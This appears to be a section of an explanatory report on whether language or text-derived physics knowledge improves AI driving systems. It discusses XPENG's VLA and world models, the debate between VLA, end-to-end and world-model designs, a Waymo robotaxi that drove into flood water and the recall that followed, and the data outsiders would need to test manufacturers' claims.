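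| Version | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary captions | 61.7 |
| With causes, laws and effects | 63.3 |
| With descriptions of what to avoid as well | 67.3 |
| With both, after further training | 71.0 |

About 60% of the improvement came from better prompts, with no change to the video model. This suggests that the video model could already generate more realistic motion than it did with ordinary captions. It is also direct evidence that knowledge of physics can pass from one model to another as text, though the models that wrote the text had probably learned from images as well.

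GPT-5.5 judged the videos in this test, and a GPT model had also written the descriptions, so the scores may have been biased towards videos that matched GPT models' predictions of what should happen. The full method raised the score less, from 40.2 to 43.4, on a test that compares generated videos with real recordings.

*Physis-Lang* shows driving only in a few example videos, without measurements. Since Wang's team also tested Cosmos 3 Nano, researchers could add similar descriptions to VehDyn's captions and measure the braking distances. A sentence such as "wet stone gives the tyres less grip, so the car takes longer to stop" might change the distance in the right direction. But it doesn't contain enough information to change 24 m into 41 m, because the model would need friction coefficients and a way to work out the car's motion from them.

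## Evidence from vehicles in commercial use

Carmakers have already had to decide how much their driving systems should rely on language. XPENG, a Chinese manufacturer, sells cars that run a vision-language-action model (VLA). Over the past year, the company has removed language from one part of that system and kept it in others.

### Driving without describing the scene

Some VLAs describe the scene in words before they plan a path. XPENG (2025) said that its second-generation model, VLA 2.0, eliminated this "language translation" step. The model turns camera images into "implicit tokens", internal codes that don't have to correspond to words, and turns those into actions. NYU's *XPENG VLA2.0* (2025), the abstract of a talk by XPENG's Xianming Liu, gives as the reason that the design "bypasses language bottlenecks".

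Describing a scene in words can lose physical detail. In the SceneFactory simulator, "wet asphalt" covers surfaces with anything from good grip to almost none. Internal codes could preserve such differences if the cameras can detect them, and the car doesn't have to wait for a model to write a sentence.

XPENG's world-model team also claims, at the start of *X-Foresight* (2026), that physical knowledge "resides mainly in videos". The team trained its model on about 280,000 hours of driving and compared it with VLAs that don't predict future video. This comparison tests the value of prediction but not the value of text.

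A driving system can drop the written description and still use a language model. *X-Mind* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), another XPENG paper, describes the core of its driving system as a large language model. The paper doesn't say whether training started from weights pretrained on text, so the model could still contain physics learned from text.

Language also remains an input. The prompt for *X-Foresight* includes written instructions and the car's destination. After an upgrade in August 2026, drivers could tell the car aloud to pull over or park nearby, according to the Chinese newspaper report *小鹏第二代VLA大模型迎来首次重大升级 AI开始理解"时间* (吴, 2026). XPENG's robotaxi has a separate vision-language model for communicating with passengers and pedestrians.

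### What XPENG's models learn to predict

Ordinary driving contains few emergencies, so the *X-Foresight* team had its model train more often on eventful moments. They gave each moment a score based on the car's acceleration along the road, a_x, and sideways, a_y. In each of three short periods around that moment, they found the largest value of

λ_x|a_x| + λ_y|a_y|

where λ_x and λ_y are fixed weights, and added the three values together.

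This method works less well on slippery roads. On ice with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.1, a car sliding towards a junction slows at about 1 m/s², so even a long slide would score only a third as high as a routine stop at 3 m/s². The team also chose some moments at random, so the slide could still appear in training, but the scoring would not favour it. They sorted their recordings into eight broad categories, such as lane changes and congestion, none of which concerns weather or the road surface.

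*X-Mind* predicts a simple top-down drawing instead of realistic video. The drawing shows the road, other road users, traffic lights, the route and the speed limit. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out visual texture, which they consider irrelevant to planning. Leaving out texture also removes the shine of a wet road. The model could still detect the shine in the camera images it receives, but nothing in the drawing distinguishes a slippery road from a dry one.

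The researchers compared planned paths with recorded ones over 6 s. The table gives the average errors, presumably in metres.

| What the model draws before planning | Sideways error | Error along the road |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.240 | 1.298 |
| The current scene | 0.187 | 1.213 |
| The next frame | 0.184 | 1.212 |
| The next 12 frames | 0.177 | 1.185 |

In Zhao and colleagues' own results, drawing the current scene accounts for 84% of the improvement in sideways error and 75% of the improvement in error along the road. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to see the road layout and traffic more clearly, although the researchers conclude that it comes fundamentally from predicting the future. The error along the road, which depends on speed and braking, fell by only 9% in all.

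In June, 凤凰网科技's *小鹏世界模型进化出预测未来能力* (2026) reported that XPENG would build this kind of prediction into VLA 2.0. The August upgrade let the car predict what nearby road users would do over the next 6 s and remember the previous 30 s. A memory that long might include the last time the car braked, which could help the model estimate how well the tires grip the road.

### VLA 3.0 and WorldGPT

XPENG presented a layered design for cars and robots in November 2026. Monika (2026), in *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots*, describes three layers. System 2 interprets goals, reasons and plans tasks. System 1 chooses actions in response to the surroundings, and System 0 handles real-time control. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 calls the design VLA 3.0 in *登顶Waymo智驾榜单，12个SOTA* (2026). System 1, the driving layer, builds on the earlier VLA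 2.0, according to TechWeb's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026).

In this arrangement, knowledge from text would most naturally enter through System 2, which could reason that a bridge may be icy and request a lower speed. It is unclear whether System 1 would respond. Researchers have tested this question in other VLAs by editing their written reasoning, with mixed results.

XPENG also announced software that coordinates the motor, brakes, steering and suspension. Its first new function adjusts *regenerative braking*, in which the motor slows the car and recharges the battery, to suit "road conditions". Monika reports that the function gives 12.4% more range in congested traffic than driving with regenerative braking switched off. That figure measures energy saved and doesn't show whether the function responds to ice.

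The model behind VLA 3.0 is WorldGPT, a world model that also plans actions. It takes about one second of camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, then generates video of the next few seconds and plans a path through it. XPENG trained it on data from six kinds of machine, including cars, robot arms, drones and boats, reasoning that their controls differ but the same physical laws govern what their cameras see. This seems plausible for judging a closing gap, but a model can't learn much about tyres from drone or boat data.

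WorldGPT is too large to run in a car, so XPENG trains smaller models to reproduce what it does, a process called *distillation*. 机器之心 reports that WorldGPT came first on 12 public tests. One of them, from the American robotaxi company Waymo, covers 4,021 rare driving situations and relies mainly on people's ratings of the planned driving. WorldGPT scored 8.3132 on that test, but this result is for the large model rather than the smaller ones that run in the cars.

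Speed is less of an obstacle for these smaller models than for the general-purpose models in the car park trial. One version, for an older Nvidia chip, plans a new path 12 times a second, so a car at 50 km/h travels 1.2 m between plans. Ordinary vision-language models take several seconds per plan on the same chip. This faster version still passes its compressed camera data to a language model.

### The dispute over VLA, end-to-end and world-model designs

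Chinese manufacturers and researchers disagree about whether driving systems need language. *VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (2026), an article in the Chinese automotive newspaper 中国汽车报, sets out the arguments. An *end-to-end* system uses a neural network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, without separate programs for perception, prediction and planning.

Supporters of end-to-end designs value their simplicity and speed, and point out that information doesn't get lost between separate programs. Critics reply that these systems need enormous amounts of good data, struggle with meaning and logic, and make decisions that engineers can't easily explain. Supporters of VLAs say they can understand what a scene means, follow spoken requests and explain their decisions in words. Critics object that adding a language module doesn't make a system think in a way suited to driving, and may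 not make a car reliable enough.

AutoVLA's path usually agreed with its written decision, but barely changed when researchers reversed that decision. This weakens the case for explanations, because an engineer who relied on one to find a fault could look in the wrong place.

World-model supporters argue that a model that copies drivers can learn what they did without learning what each action causes. They add that recorded driving provides little guidance on actions relative to the amount of video, while a model that predicts the video itself can learn from every frame. 钛媒体's *端到端之后，AI 智驾进入“造世界”阶段* makes this case but cautions that a world model's video can be stable without being physically accurate, and that these models still need plenty of real data for conditions such as extreme weather.

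The three labels overlap. VLA 2.0 is end-to-end because it goes directly from images to actions, and XPENG (2026) describes it and the company's world model as complementary. The VLA learns mainly from human driving, and the world model learns by predicting how scenes change. Wang and colleagues built VLA-World, which both writes out its reasoning and generates future pictures. Their team includes two Huawei researchers, but the paper doesn't show what Huawei's production cars use. According to 机器之心, Tesla's FSD V15 software shares a vision encoder with the company's humanoid robot, and Tesla trained that encoder on millions of internet videos.

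Jia Xiaosong, a researcher at Fudan University, thinks the argument over architecture misses the main problem. In an interview with 雷峰网, *复旦贾萧松：VLA、WAM新架构层出不穷，但真正的瓶颈不在模型架构*, he describes training a model on almost unlimited driving data from a simple version of the CARLA simulator. More data and larger models never improved its driving from acceptable to perfect. The model had trouble learning to stop at red lights because moving when the car in front moved was correct in most of the recordings.

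Jia blames imitation training, which rewards a model for resembling the recorded driver rather than for making a good decision. If drivers handle the same scene in different ways, the model may learn an average that suits none of them. The same could happen on roads that look alike but differ in grip. Suppose half the recorded emergency stops from 50 km/h took 14 m on a dry road, and half took 98 m on ice that looked the same on camera. The average is 56 m, and a car that began braking 56 m from where it needed to stop would overshoot by 42 m on the ice.

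He proposes training first by imitation and then by practice with rewards. He also thinks cars will need hand-written rules for a long time, because nobody can fully predict what a neural network will do. If he is right, whether a model learns from text or video matters less than whether its training penalises the car for stopping too late.

### A robotaxi that drove into flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Next Web (2026) reports that the incident happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that nobody was hurt.

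Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they "may slow but not stop" for a potentially impassable flooded lane. It reported this defect to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), but left the space for the cause blank. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall restates the defect but contains no independent finding about its cause.

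Neither document identifies the type of model that made the decision, so they don't show whether a language model was involved. They also don't establish why the car kept going. The software may have underestimated the depth, failed to predict what deep water does to a car, or judged that stopping on a fast road was more dangerous. Lack of room to brake seems less likely, because stopping from 64 km/h takes about 33 m of braking on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, and Waymo's account says the car continued at reduced speed, not that it tried to stop and failed. However, the report doesn't state how far away the water was when the car detected it.

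Depth matters because water lifts a car. A 2,000 kg car that covers 9 m² of road begins to float when the water rises above its underside by about

2,000 kg ÷ (1,000 kg/m³ × 9 m²) ≈ 0.22 m

This assumes that no water gets into the car. At half that height, the tyres carry only half the car's weight, so they have only half their usual grip, and braking distance doubles if we ignore the drag of the water. The ordinary stopping formula leaves this out because it assumes that the road supports the car's full weight. A language model could learn this from reading, but a camera shows only the surface of the water. The model would need the depth from a map, another sensor or a visible clue, such as how far the water comes up a parked car's wheels.

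On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather restrictions to keep vehicles away from fast roads with a higher risk of flooding. This first remedy didn't depend on better judgement by the car. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

Waymo issued two more recalls in November, days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

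These failures involve road closures and human signals, not physics. Supporters of VLAs would expect language to help here, because the difficulty is in understanding what a scene means. But XPENG says that after it removed the language step, VLA 2.0 learned to recognise hand gestures without specific training.

### What a fleet's record can show

A fleet's record can show whether a complete system is safe in the places and weather where it operates. It can't show whether knowledge from text made the system safer or less safe, because the system also depends on training on driving data, several sensors, hand-written rules and conventional controllers. If a robotaxi stops safely on a wet road, for example, its anti-lock brakes may have contributed more than anything the model learned from text.

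Upgrades don't isolate one cause either. XPENG's August upgrade made the model in the car 3.5 times as large, added the longer memory and the 6 s predictions, and sped up responses. 吴 reports a 20-fold improvement in overall safety ability. Even if that figure is accurate, nobody outside the company can tell which change produced it. XPENG also reports that its assistance system covered more than half of the distance driven in its first month. That figure measures how much people used the system, and a human was there to take over.

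Restrictions that keep cars away from ice and floods also reduce the evidence of how the cars would handle those conditions. If Waymo's cars have fewer flood incidents after April, it may be because they encounter less flood water.

Several of the claims above rest only on a manufacturer's word. The table lists information that would let other people test them.

| Claim | Information needed for a test |
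|---|---|
| VLA 2.0 drives without translating images into words | Where its starting weights came from, and how it drives when they come from training without text |
| XPENG's world model learns physical laws from video | Its predicted braking distances on surfaces with known friction |
| The August upgrade made driving 20 times safer | How XPENG measured safety, in what weather, and how often drivers took over |
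| Waymo's car detected the flood water and slowed down | The distance at detection, the estimated depth and the speeds it planned |

The most useful disclosure about driving on ice would be a log of the deceleration the model requested and the deceleration the car achieved. Suppose a car slides through a junction after the model requested 5 m/s² and the tyres delivered only 1 m/s². The controller braked as hard as the grip allowed, but the model had overestimated that grip. At 50 km/h, a model that predicted ice would have requested about 1 m/s², starting nearly 100 m before the junction.
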